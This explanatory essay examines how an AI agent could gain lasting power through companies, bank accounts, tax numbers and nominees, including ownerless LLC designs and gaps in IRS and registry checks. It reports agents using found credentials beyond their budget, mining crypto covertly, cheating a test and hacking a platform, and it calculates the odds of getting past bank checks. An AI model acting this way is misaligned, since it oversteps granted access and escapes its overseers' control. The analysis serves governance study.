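# The institutional steps an AI system would need to acquire real-world power

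## How institutions delegate power and where they can refuse

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks by using tools such as browsers, accounts and payment services. People use agents to write software, buy goods, book travel and trade. Nearly all of these uses depend on permissions that an institution already gave to a person or firm. For example, a bank opened the account, a registry recorded the company, and a cloud provider rented out the computers. The agent is not a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. To keep anything for long, it has to work through a legal person or through a system that doesn't check who is using it.

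Power here means lasting control over money, property, computers or people, which others either respect or cannot easily undo. An agent that spends $50 from its user's card has little power over the user's money, because the user can cancel the card. A company that owns a building has power over it because tenants, courts and the land registry all treat the company as the owner. Whoever holds the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet has power over the coins because nobody else can move them.

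### Why an agent might seek resources

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an AI agent needs money, energy and above all computing power whatever its goal, since it cannot run without computing power. They call this a "resource constraint thesis". The broader idea, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, because some things are useful for almost any goal.

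*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. It describes a position by the set of gambles available from it, where a gamble is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Suppose every gamble available in position B lies strictly inside the set available in position A. From A, the agent can then do anything it could do from B, and can also shift the odds slightly in any direction. It can therefore improve on the best gamble at B by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This holds for any agent that maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes. An observer who knows nothing else about the agent's goals can therefore predict that it will choose A, and even that it will run some small risk to get there. Money, energy and computing power come close to giving this kind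 of advantage, though Tarsney concedes that treating them this way requires considerable idealisation.

The result also doesn't cover most real choices, which open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Different goals call for different kinds of power. An agent that finds nearly every outcome acceptable wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds nearly every outcome dismal wants the means to bring about the rare good one. He thinks the prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger for agents with a real chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

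Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the published theorems establish this. These arguments also assume that AI systems have stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point to research that casts doubt on whether language models do.

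The actual behavior of agents falls between these positions. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to improve another AI system on a fixed budget. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, found the credentials for its own model in its working environment (a credential is a password, key, token or certificate that a computer system accepts as proof of identity or permission). It wrote scripts that sent requests to about 14 models, checked its remaining balance before and after each request, and confirmed that the balance had not changed. A second AI system monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped it after 15 successful requests worth about six cents. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME when it tried to mine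 cryptocurrency without being told to and opened a hidden connection from its closed system to the internet.

These incidents support the modest claim that agents sometimes seek resources beyond their allotment without being told to. Six cents of model time is far from the degree of pursuit that Thorstad asks his opponents to demonstrate. But he also takes comfort in language models' ability to explain why a harmful shortcut would be wrong. An agent that tests whether its spending shows up on the meter suggests that this ability doesn't guarantee restraint.

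### Why the resources sit behind institutions

Hadfield and Koh borrow an example from Mustafa Suleyman in which an agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The agent must enter into transactions with suppliers, customers and payment firms. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a start-up whose founder hands market research, product design and fundraising to a team of agents. The research agent has to buy data that is not public, which requires someone who can sign a contract and someone who can sue if the seller does not deliver.

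*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relates loss of control to an agent's level of independence. At the lowest level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computers and means of payment, and can easily stop the agent by shutting down its process or revoking its credentials. At the next level, the agent earns at least as much as it costs to run, but it still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to someone's identity. Whoever controls that host or account can disable the agent, however much money it has. Shutting down one machine stops being enough only when an agent can rent new computers and copy itself onto them.

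That last ability worries people who study catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that an AI system able to earn money, obtain computers and maintain copies of itself could permanently escape human control, and it lists identity checks among the few areas where models still fell short. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on some of the steps involved, including buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a know-your-customer check, the identity check that the law requires financial firms to make on their customers. On 11 such tasks, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a success rate below 5% for the best model of early 2023 and above 60% for two models by summer 2025. The tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and a real attempt would have to string several together without anyone noticing. Newer models have also overtaken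 the ones tested, so the 60% is better read as a floor for simplified tasks than as an estimate of what would happen at a bank.

### Persuading and breaking in

A capable system might persuade a person to act for it, or break into someone else's computers, instead of applying to an institution.

There is evidence that AI systems can both persuade people and break into computer systems. AISI found that larger models shift people's views on political questions more than smaller ones do, and that training a model to persuade increases the effect. Changing an opinion in conversation is easier, though, than getting someone to sign for a company. In July 2026, without any institution's approval, OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines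 the attack, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat on a test and that 700 joined the attack.

So the checks that banks and registries make are no general defence against a capable AI system, but they still matter for power that lasts. A person whom an agent has persuaded usually contributes something specific, such as a name, an account or a signature, and the bank then checks that person. An agent that has broken in is using something that belongs to someone else, and an owner who notices can change the passwords and call the police. There are serious exceptions, because nobody can recall copied data, stolen cryptocurrency is very hard to get back, and some harms need only a few hours of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*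 (2026) describes a similar limit for agents inside AI companies, which could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

### A company card

A chain of delegation is the series of grants, from a person or institution down to software, that lets the software act with legal or practical effect. For example, a registry records a company. The company's director opens a bank account, and the bank checks who the director is and who ultimately owns the firm. The bank issues a card in an employee's name, with a limit of $2,000 a month. The employee gives the card number to an AI agent and tells it to book trains.

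Responsibility should pass down the chain along with the power to spend. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a transfer of authority together with responsibility and accountability. If the agent books forty tickets to the wrong city, the employee answers to the director and the company answers to the bank. Each of them is, or leads to, an accountable person, meaning a human whom a court, regulator or bank can find and hold responsible for what the software does. Arbel and colleagues call the task of tying every AI action to such a human "thin" identification and compare it to know-your-customer rules.

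The company can also attach conditions to the grant. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which turns legal ideas of delegation into rules that a computer system can enforce, lists several that a finance department would recognise. A card may work only for travel, or only until December. A large purchase may need two signatures. The employee may be barred from passing the card on, or may be allowed to pass it to someone who cannot pass it on again. The least restrictive option is full delegation, in which the agent speaks for the employee without any limit.

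The weakest step is the last one, where the railway's website receives a card number but has no way to check whether the employee or the agent typed it, or whether anyone allowed the agent to have it. The company may have forbidden passing cards on, but that rule cannot block the purchase unless the payment system enforces it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of agent systems generally. It traces authority from a human through an operator and one or more layers of agents to the tool that acts, and concludes that the hierarchy only describes how authority ought to flow until systems check each consequential action against that whole chain.

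### Four ways software comes to hold authority

*A person openly sponsors it.* The employee tells the company about the travel agent, and the company agrees. The bank can find a human who knows what the software is for and can stop it. Most commercial agents work this way. The principal–agent problem remains, in that whoever does the work may not do what the person in charge wanted. Tomašev and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how many agents one human can reliably oversee.

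A nominee is a person who lends their name to a company, account or job that someone or something else controls. On paper this looks the same as sponsorship, because a real person with real documents passes every identity check. The difference is who gives the instructions, which a passport does not show.

Some forms of authority require no identity check. Control of a cryptocurrency wallet depends on possessing a key, as Qu and colleagues note, and nobody checks who holds it. Some American states will register a company without asking who owns it. Software can hold this kind of authority without a named human, but only to the extent that other institutions accept it. A company that no bank will serve can still sign contracts, but it has trouble making payments.

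*The software uses authority granted to someone else.* In *RSIGym*, the Opus 5 agent took credentials meant for running its own model and used them for another purpose. A thief who uses a stolen password does the same. The institution did make a check earlier, but on a different party or for a different use.

A single agent can hold authority in several of these ways at once. If the travel agent starts renting computers on the company card, it still has a sponsor for its train bookings but not for the rentals. The label therefore applies to each grant of authority, and an agent that began with an honest sponsor may end up with a good deal of authority that nobody approved.

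### Four questions for any case

News that an AI has opened an account or founded a firm usually leaves out the details needed to judge the safeguard. A reader can find them by asking four questions.

1. What does the institution check, and who does the checking? A bank may examine a passport, a face, an address or the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls a company. Its own staff may do this, or an outside firm that also serves its competitors. A check can establish that a person exists and reveal nothing about who is in charge.

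2. What did a person still do? Someone may have scanned their face, signed a form or paid the first fee. If a human took the one step that the institution cares about, the case is evidence about sponsors or nominees, and says little about software acting alone.

3. Can anyone undo the grant? Revocation means withdrawing a credential, account, licence or registration after someone has granted it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) sets a demanding standard: the user should be able to end the software's authority without closing the account, and doing so should kill active credentials and halt any action still waiting to run. Without effective revocation, the paper argues, delegation begins to resemble handing over the account. Speed matters here as well, because cancelling a card does not reverse a completed trade.

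4. What other route exists? A refusal stops an applicant only if the applicant has nowhere else to go. A chokepoint is a step in the chain where an institution can refuse and where no easy substitute exists. Cryptocurrency is the substitute that comes up most often. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) calls it a pathway into the economy for agents, and Qu and colleagues list services that already sell model access and cloud computing for it.

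### The arithmetic of a chain

How much a refusal matters depends on how the steps combine. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent needs a company, a bank account and computing power. It obtains the company with probability 0.9 and the computing power with probability 0.8. There are ten banks, and each accepts it with probability 0.1.

The agent needs a company, a bank account and computing power, so the probabilities of getting each one multiply. Only one of the ten banks has to accept it. If the banks decide independently, all ten refuse with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the agent gets an account with probability 0.65. The whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.47, even though each bank rejects nine applications in ten. With 22 banks, the chance of getting an account would be 0.90. Adding banks could never raise the chain's probability above 0.9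 × 0.8 = 0.72, the chance of getting both the company and the computing power.

If all ten banks instead rely on one shared check, such as the same outside identity firm, they all accept or all refuse. The chance of getting an account then falls to 0.1 and the chance of completing the chain falls to 0.07, even though no bank has become stricter.

| How the banks decide (invented numbers) | Chance of an account | Chance of the whole chain |
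|---|---|---|
| Ten independent decisions, 0.1 each | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| One shared check, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Papers convincing one time in five; each bank then accepts half the time | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Ten tries, the chance rising from 0.10 to 0.55 as the applicant learns | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The ten banks' decisions are probably not independent. Even without a common supplier, the banks see the same company and documents, so what puts one off will probably put off the next. In the third row of the table, which accounts for this, the average bank still accepts one application in ten, but the chain succeeds about a seventh of the time, compared with nearly half when the decisions were independent.

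It also doesn't show the effect of learning, which works in the opposite direction. An applicant who finds out why the first bank refused can correct the next form, and agents can share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. In the fourth row, the chance rises by 0.05 with every attempt, and ten banks then offer almost no protection.

A shared check is more likely than ten separate ones to keep the agent out entirely, but its failures are larger. In both of the first two rows, an agent that applies everywhere can expect one account on average. With separate decisions, it will usually get none, one or two. With a shared check, it gets none nine times out of ten, but in the remaining case it gets all ten, and closing one account then achieves very little.

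The three steps also depend on each other. A nominee with good papers helps at the registry, the bank and the cloud provider. A company with no human owner may pass the registry easily but then do worse at every bank.

Finally, the 0.47 is the chance of obtaining the three grants, and power as defined above has to last. If each grant independently had an even chance of surviving its first year, and the agent could not replace any it lost, the probability that it would obtain all three and still hold them at the end of that year would be 0.47 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. Qu and colleagues state that copies of an agent persist once new ones appear faster than anyone can take the old ones down. The same applies to bank accounts, so closing any single account has little effect on an agent that can open them faster than banks close them.

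## Forming a company without a human owner

An AI agent that controlled a company could own property and sign contracts in the company's name. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows software to direct a company that has no human owner. On 1 May 2026 a small project called ClawBank announced that its AI agent, Manfred, had formed a company by itself. This is a separate claim from Bayern's, because a company can have a human owner or end up with none, whether software or a human files its papers.

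### A contract that follows a program

Bayern writes about the limited liability company, or LLC, a US business form governed mostly by a private contract called the operating agreement. State law fills gaps in the agreement and adds a few rules that the agreement cannot change.

Contracts often make people's duties depend on something outside the contract. For example, a lease can raise the rent each year by the official inflation rate, which neither the landlord nor the tenant controls. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern argues that an operating agreement can tie a company's decisions to a program's output in the same way. If the agreement commits the company to buying whatever the program orders, the company has decided to buy a server once the program orders one. The program does not need to be intelligent, and Bayern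 suggests that a simple online broker of cloud computing would do. But a court must be able to verify the program's output, or nobody could tell what the company had decided.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as tools of the persons who use them, and a company can count as a "person".

In an ordinary LLC the owners, whom the law calls members, could still overrule the program or rewrite the agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps that would leave the company with no members:

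1. A human founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that follows the program's decisions.
3. The founder transfers to the company any machines the program runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws.

In Bayern's view, the company survives the founder's departure, and nobody inside it has the power to change its instructions. Regulators can still prohibit some of its actions, creditors can sue it, and the state can seek to dissolve it. If the program doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the company loses by default, so Bayern suggests the company might keep a lawyer on retainer from the start, with authority only to respond to claims.

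The founder's withdrawal is the contested step. Many states base their LLC law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. It must then wind up its business by paying its debts and distributing what is left. The act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot alter does not include the 90-day limit, so the agreement can arguably remove it. New York dissolves an LLC that has no members, with exceptions, while Virginia, when Bayern wrote, set no default deadline for replacing the last member.

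### Two companies that own each other

Bayern has a second design that does not depend on winning this argument. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that follows the program. A then admits B as a member, and B admits A. When the founder withdraws from both, each company's only remaining member is the other company.

The 90-day period never starts, because each company has a member. LLC law has long allowed one company to be a member of another, so the membership looks normal on paper. The arrangement works less well with corporations. Delaware, for example, prevents a corporation from voting its own shares through another corporation it controls, a rule meant to stop directors from entrenching themselves. Bayern finds no such rule in the typical LLC statute. He argues that adding one would achieve little, since the operating agreements already settle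 what each company does, so A and B never need to vote on anything.

He also describes companies whose human members can do nothing. One imaginary LLC has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum. Its agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision, but twenty have promised to vote no. That leaves at most 980 yes votes, so no change can pass. Four people who support the project could get much the same result by agreeing to interfere with the program only if they are unanimous.

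Bayern calls the arrangement "fragile" if the founder stays on as the only member. By default, a sole member can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's gains. The program may run the business day to day, but the founder can end that whenever he likes.

### Whether a court would go along with it

The lawyer Matt Scherer has argued that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member leaves. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so in his view a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also points out that LLC statutes put members or managers in charge, and that New York's statute uses human pronouns for a manager.

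Bayern replies that a definition at the front of a statute doesn't override the rules that follow it. New York's definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and a later section of the same statute provides for companies that temporarily have no members. Virginia's law even mentions LLCs that have no members when they come into existence. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, so the statute's pronouns can hardly limit management to humans.

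Bayern's reading of the wording is the stronger one, but wording might not decide the case. The 90-day limit suggests that the drafters thought of a memberless company as a temporary accident, perhaps after an owner's death. A judge guided by that purpose could rule that two shells that own each other have no real member. A judge could also find that the founder never truly left, and hold him liable for the company's debts. Bayern expects courts to be more reluctant to intervene. They rarely dissolve a functioning business even when its members are deadlocked, and single-owner companies, now common, once looked like a loophole too. Someone would also have to discover the arrangement before challenging it, and operating agreements are usually private.

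No court appears to have ruled on either the memberless LLC or the pair that own each other. The nearest decisions concern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that govern shared funds through software and members' votes. In 2023 a US regulator won a judgment that one of them, Ooki DAO, was a "person" that had broken the law. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) notes that this was a precedent for liability, not standing, so it gives little support for letting software enforce its contracts in court. The court also entered the judgment by default, because Ooki DAO did not answer the suit.

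Bayern needs only one state to accept his reading. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal governance, so an ownerless LLC that was valid in one state could do business in the others. Bayern accepts that legislatures could change the law to prevent this. They could also regulate such companies openly. Fortune (2026) reports that Delaware has proposed a type of company managed by an AI agent and with a single member, while some other states have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood.

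### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted much of Bayern's legal analysis. His article *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) uses that name for companies with no human controller and argues that they would prosper first and most in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activity. In lawful business, software would have to compete with humans who are at least as good at the work. In crime, it would have an advantage over human rivals because nobody can imprison it and it has no fear of being caught. The software could also trade and accumulate wealth behind the company's identity, and the people who dealt with it might never learn that no human was in charge.

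LoPucki doubted that governments could respond. In the United States, they often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller. A company that faces a new restriction can move to another state or country. He expected some jurisdictions to welcome what others had banned, because they compete for registration fees. Bayern quotes LoPucki's remark that the "survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of the argument, but leaves discussion of the dangers for another time.

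The weak part of LoPucki's argument is the step from an AI system having a company to it getting away with crime. The system cannot go to prison, but it can still lose its bank account and servers. His point about registries has held up better, as the Manfred announcement showed.

### What ClawBank announced and what it showed

On 1 May ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents, said that an agent called Manfred had formed a company and obtained a tax number, a federally insured US bank account, and a crypto wallet. The agent is named after Manfred Macx, the hero of Charles Stross's science fiction novel *Accelerando*. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, works through a software company in Kent, Ohio, according to BlockEden.xyz, which sells infrastructure for cryptocurrency applications.

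CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, covered the announcement that day in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026). Conder said in an emailed statement included in the article that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously started and finished forming its own corporation. Conder also said in an interview that Manfred could already move money between its account and more than 30 cryptocurrencies, but its trading feature was not yet ready.

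JBizNews reports that ClawBank, in a post on X, cited the registration of a company called Aineko LLC in Ohio, the one detail it gave that an outsider could check. ClawBank also said in the post that the agent had acted without any direct instruction to form a company.

| ClawBank's claim | Support given for it | What the published accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An Ohio company exists | A state registration for Aineko LLC | Who signed the filing and who owns the company |
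| Manfred formed it without direct instruction | ClawBank's word | The agent's instructions and a log of its actions |
| The company has a tax number | Statements by ClawBank and Manfred | The human named on the application |
| It has a bank account | Statements by ClawBank and Manfred | The bank, the account holder and whom the bank checked |
| It has a crypto wallet | Statements by ClawBank and Manfred | Who holds the keys |

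Reports about the bank account are also hard to reconcile. BlockEden.xyz reports that Manfred opened an account in the new company's name, but according to JBizNews, Manfred had already claimed to have one in a manifesto published before the Ohio registration. A company cannot hold an account before it exists, so either the manifesto was wrong or the account belonged to someone else.

Press coverage did little to clear this up. In *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, da Costa hedged nearly every claim with "reportedly" or "purportedly", and quoted Manfred as saying, "I do not need permission to exist." BlockEden.xyz stated flatly that no human signed the founding documents or typed answers into the tax office's website, but produced no document or log to support this. ClawBank was also advertising, since the same post announced that other agents using its service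 could now launch registered US companies.

Manfred plausibly filled in the forms, since agents in 2026 can do much harder things than complete an online application. It would be more significant if no human owned or controlled Aineko LLC, but none of these accounts establishes that. BlockEden.xyz describes the company as an LLC with a single controller, and nobody has reported that a founder withdrew. If Conder or his firm is the only member, the company has the structure that Bayern called fragile, and Conder can overrule Manfred at any time.

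### The human on the tax form

The next step, getting an employer identification number (EIN), does require a human. An American business needs an EIN to file most business tax returns and often to open a bank account. It applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form SS-4 and must name a "responsible party". The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* defines this as someone who owns or effectively controls the business and manages its funds and assets. Except for government bodies, the responsible party must be a human, and the form has a field for that person's taxpayer number. Nominees cannot apply for an EIN and should not be listed as the responsible party. If the responsible party changes, the company has 60 days to report it.

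Until December 2017, a company could name another company as its responsible party, according to National Law Review's *IRS Makes Changes to EIN Application Process* (2018). Before then, Bayern's two LLCs could have named each other, at least on paper. Now each needs a human for its own form, and the IRS repeats in its instructions to staff that a mailed or faxed application cannot list an entity as the responsible party. Some foreign applicants who have no taxpayer number are exempt from the requirement to provide one, but they cannot use the online system.

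A human founder may be necessary only once, because an LLC can found another LLC. Software that controlled one company could in principle have it register more. But the tax form still requires a human for each new company that needs a tax identification number.

The accounts by Griffin, da Costa and JBizNews don't name the responsible party for Aineko LLC, and BlockEden.xyz raises the question but cannot answer it. The form may name Conder or another person who controls the company, in which case it is accurate and the "zero-human company" has a human in charge. It may instead name a nominee, which the rules forbid, or contain false details. The first possibility is the simplest and fits ClawBank's statement that the company operates within existing US frameworks, "with ownership and tax rules still applying where required". A copy of the application would probably show which possibility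 is true.

The IRS is poorly placed to notice if the form is wrong. *Further Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen the Controls* (2025), an audit of the application process by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports that the IRS issued more than 8.2 million EINs in the 2024 fiscal year, about 7.2 million of them online (nearly 20,000 a day). The website validates the information as the applicant enters it and issues the number as soon as the form is complete, so no official has a chance to ask who runs the company.

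The IRS had rated its online system at the lowest of the three federal levels of identity assurance, which does not require linking the applicant to a specific real-life identity. A correct name and number could therefore come from the person they belong to, an assistant, a thief or software. TIGTA recommended moving to the second level, which requires evidence that the claimed identity exists in the real world. The IRS agreed, but promised to make the change only if its own annual evaluation supported it.

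The audit also found that applicants had been getting around the existing controls:

- Nine Social Security numbers, the identifiers that most Americans use for tax, had served for 10,271 EIN applications between 2018 and 2023, an average of more than 1,100 each.
- Between December 2020 and December 2023 the system issued 8,206 EINs in breach of a limit of one per responsible party per day.
- Errors in manual processing had allowed some applications to name a business, or a dead person, as the responsible party.

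The IRS planned to raise the daily limit to ten, starting in October 2025, because there can be good reasons to form many companies, such as needing a separate one in every state where a business operates. At that rate, one cooperative human could in principle front for 3,650 new companies a year. The rule would then do much less to limit how many companies software could acquire, since the software might need to recruit only one person.

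Better identity checks would help with stolen names but would not stop a nominee. The rule does provide someone to question afterwards. Applicants sign Form SS-4 under penalty of perjury, and the threat of prosecution may deter a nominee, though it would not deter the software.

BlockEden.xyz suggests that the IRS could invalidate Manfred's filing by clarifying its rules, but an EIN belongs permanently to the entity that received it. The IRS can deactivate the number, though the company would still exist under Ohio law. Ohio does not require LLCs to file annual reports, so a company there can go years without giving the state new information.

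### The end of ownership reporting

Under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, most small companies briefly had to report their beneficial owners to a second federal agency, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company or exercised substantial control over it, and the report included that person's date of birth, address and a copy of an identity document. Reporting began in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it finalised the exemption. Companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state still have to report, but they need not report owners who are American.

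This law did not require Aineko LLC to report anything, because by May 2026 the interim exemption covered companies formed in Ohio. BlockEden.xyz nevertheless lists the law among Manfred's legal problems.

Beneficial ownership reports did little to prevent anyone from forming a company, because they were due after the state had registered it and FinCEN did not verify that the people named were really in control. But two LLCs that owned each other and followed a program would have had no human to name. They would have had to leave the answer blank, which an investigator could have searched for, or lie, and a wilful lie was a crime. Since American companies were exempted from reporting, one can exist without any federal record of its owners until it applies for a tax number or a bank account.

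The name on the tax form is a poor replacement for the ownership database because federal law keeps tax records confidential. Congress had designed the database so that police could search it and banks could consult it with a customer's consent. A bank now has to find out for itself who owns a new business customer, and it often starts with the state registry's records.

*How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* (Pape, 2026) reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme. They changed or invented business registry records, then opened accounts at about 30 institutions, posing as businesses that were owed payments. They did not need AI to do this. Because many banks rely on the same registry, one false entry could be used at many of them.

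Ohio has at least recognised the problem. The *Memorandum of Understanding* on registration fraud between the Ohio Secretary of State and the U.S. Department of Justice lists identity theft, business impersonation and money laundering among their concerns. Working with prosecutors should help the state pursue fraud after it happens, which is different from checking a founder's identity when the company is registered.

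Some private services do verify the owner's identity. *Form Your LLC in Claude*, the financial technology company Meow's account of its own product, describes how a customer formed a Delaware LLC by instructing Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The agent asked who the beneficial owner was, and the customer then used a phone to submit a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie to an outside identity firm. Meow calls this the "only human-touch step". Meow required the selfie but Delaware did not, so a founder who filed directly with the state could have skipped it.

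### Britain's check on directors

The UK has moved in the opposite direction. For most of its history Companies House, the British company registry, recorded directors' names without checking that they existed or had agreed to serve. Since 18 November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity. Most do so through a government app that compares their face with a passport or driving licence, or through an authorised firm such as an accountant. The rule also covers "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, who generally hold more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Existing directors had to verify by their company's next annual filing, during a transition year due to end on 18 November 2026. Acting as a director without verifying is a criminal offence.

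Other parts of British company law make Bayern's designs harder to copy. Every company needs at least one human director. A company also generally cannot hold shares in its parent, which rules out the simplest form of mutual ownership.

An agent like Manfred could still prepare all the paperwork for a British company, but a human would have to show their face to the app or their documents to an authorised firm. A willing nominee could still pass the identity check, but would take a larger risk than before, because a director has legal duties and Companies House now has proof of who the director is. Each verified person also receives a personal code that links their roles in different companies, so someone who fronts for a thousand companies should be easy to spot if somebody checks. In the American case, it took an audit to find the nine Social Security numbers behind 10,271 applications.

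The British rule does little to stop a founder from registering in Ohio instead. An Ohio company can sell to British customers over the internet without filing anything at Companies House, which fits LoPucki's prediction that companies would move away from strict regulators. The company will still need a way to receive their payments.

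## Delaware's proposed AI company and the state bans on AI personhood

An ownerless LLC of the kind Bayern describes would depend on a court reading existing statutes generously. Officials in Delaware have proposed a new statute that would create a type of company whose legal manager is an AI agent. A state committee would decide who may form one. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, by contrast, have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. A bill in Ohio would also bar them from holding office in a company.

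Delaware's choice is unusually important. Nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Taxes and fees on companies supply about a third of the state's revenue. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of company "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware.

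### A bill that nobody has introduced

In 2025 Delaware's legislature told the state's AI Commission to design a "sandbox", a programme in which firms test something new under supervision while the state waives some of its rules. Patibanda-Sanchez thought at the time that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's policies, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. By the end of the year a subcommittee was turning its ideas into possible legislation, according to the *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025*.

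The result was the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. It is a draft dated 2 June, with no sponsor and no bill number. On 19 November Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced it and linked to the June text, so there is no sign of a revised version. A state representative on the subcommittee told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. Because it imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house must vote for it to pass.

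### Who could form an AIC

An AIC has exactly one member, who owns it and chooses the AI agent that will manage it. The member signs the certificate of formation under penalty of perjury, or authorises someone else to sign. The certificate names the member and becomes a public record, whereas an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate need not name any owner. One AIC cannot be the member of another, so two of them cannot own each other.

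Before forming an AIC, the future member needs approval from a committee with ten voting members. Four are the Secretary of State (who chairs it), the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the head of the AI Commission. The governor picks two lawyers and two people with experience of AI, and the Secretary of State picks the last two. A majority must approve each application, normally within 30 days, and a rejected applicant cannot appeal.

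Only Delaware companies and other organisations, not individuals, can apply to the sandbox. They disclose past convictions and lawsuits, including those of key staff, and describe the test, its risks and how they would wind it down. They may ask for exemptions from particular state rules, though the agency responsible for a rule can refuse, and criminal and consumer protection law always applies. They must also swear that they have the technical ability to terminate the agent, but the draft does not require them to demonstrate it.

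Under Delaware's proposal, officials read a founder's plan and can reject it for almost any reason, which makes it a more serious check than the IRS's automatic website. But it covers only founders who choose to apply, and anyone else can still form an ordinary LLC and let an AI agent run it.

### How an AIC would operate

An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked the main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether one could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" but added that he did not think a company would do that in the real world. The banking exclusion would not prevent an AIC from being a customer of a bank willing to accept it.

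The member would have to put in enough cash, or investments close to cash, to make the company "adequately capitalized". The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount, but the draft gives no figure. If the minimum were $100,000 and the AIC owed $50,000, it would need more than $150,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or near-cash investments. It would also need enough capital for its kind of business, which could be far more than the minimum if the business is risky.

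Before an AIC deals with anyone, it must disclose who its member is, that the law limits the member's liability, that Delaware does not endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. An AIC may run its test only with a "counterparty", which the definitions limit to organisations. Read literally, this would prevent it from selling to individual consumers. The drafters may not have intended this, because the disclosures include how to report a consumer protection problem.

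The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, and the signature can be an electronic mark. The member keeps the records for at least two years after the test and gives the state access on request. Outsiders had no such log in Manfred's case. The agent writes the log itself, so an investigator would still want to compare it with records from the bank and the suppliers. Journalists and competitors could not make that comparison, because the draft exempts documents submitted to the sandbox's officials from the state's freedom of information law.

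Two presumptions in the draft address the difficulty of proving what an AI agent intended or knew. The law would presume that an agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Fraud, for example, normally requires proof that the defendant meant to deceive. If the agent advertised an untested product as tested, a buyer would not have to show that a language model can form an intention. The law would also presume that the agent and the company know whatever the agent can derive from its training, which might be almost any public fact for a model trained on much of the internet. Both presumptions help people who sue the company, but they do not make the member responsible for what the agent is presumed to have intended.

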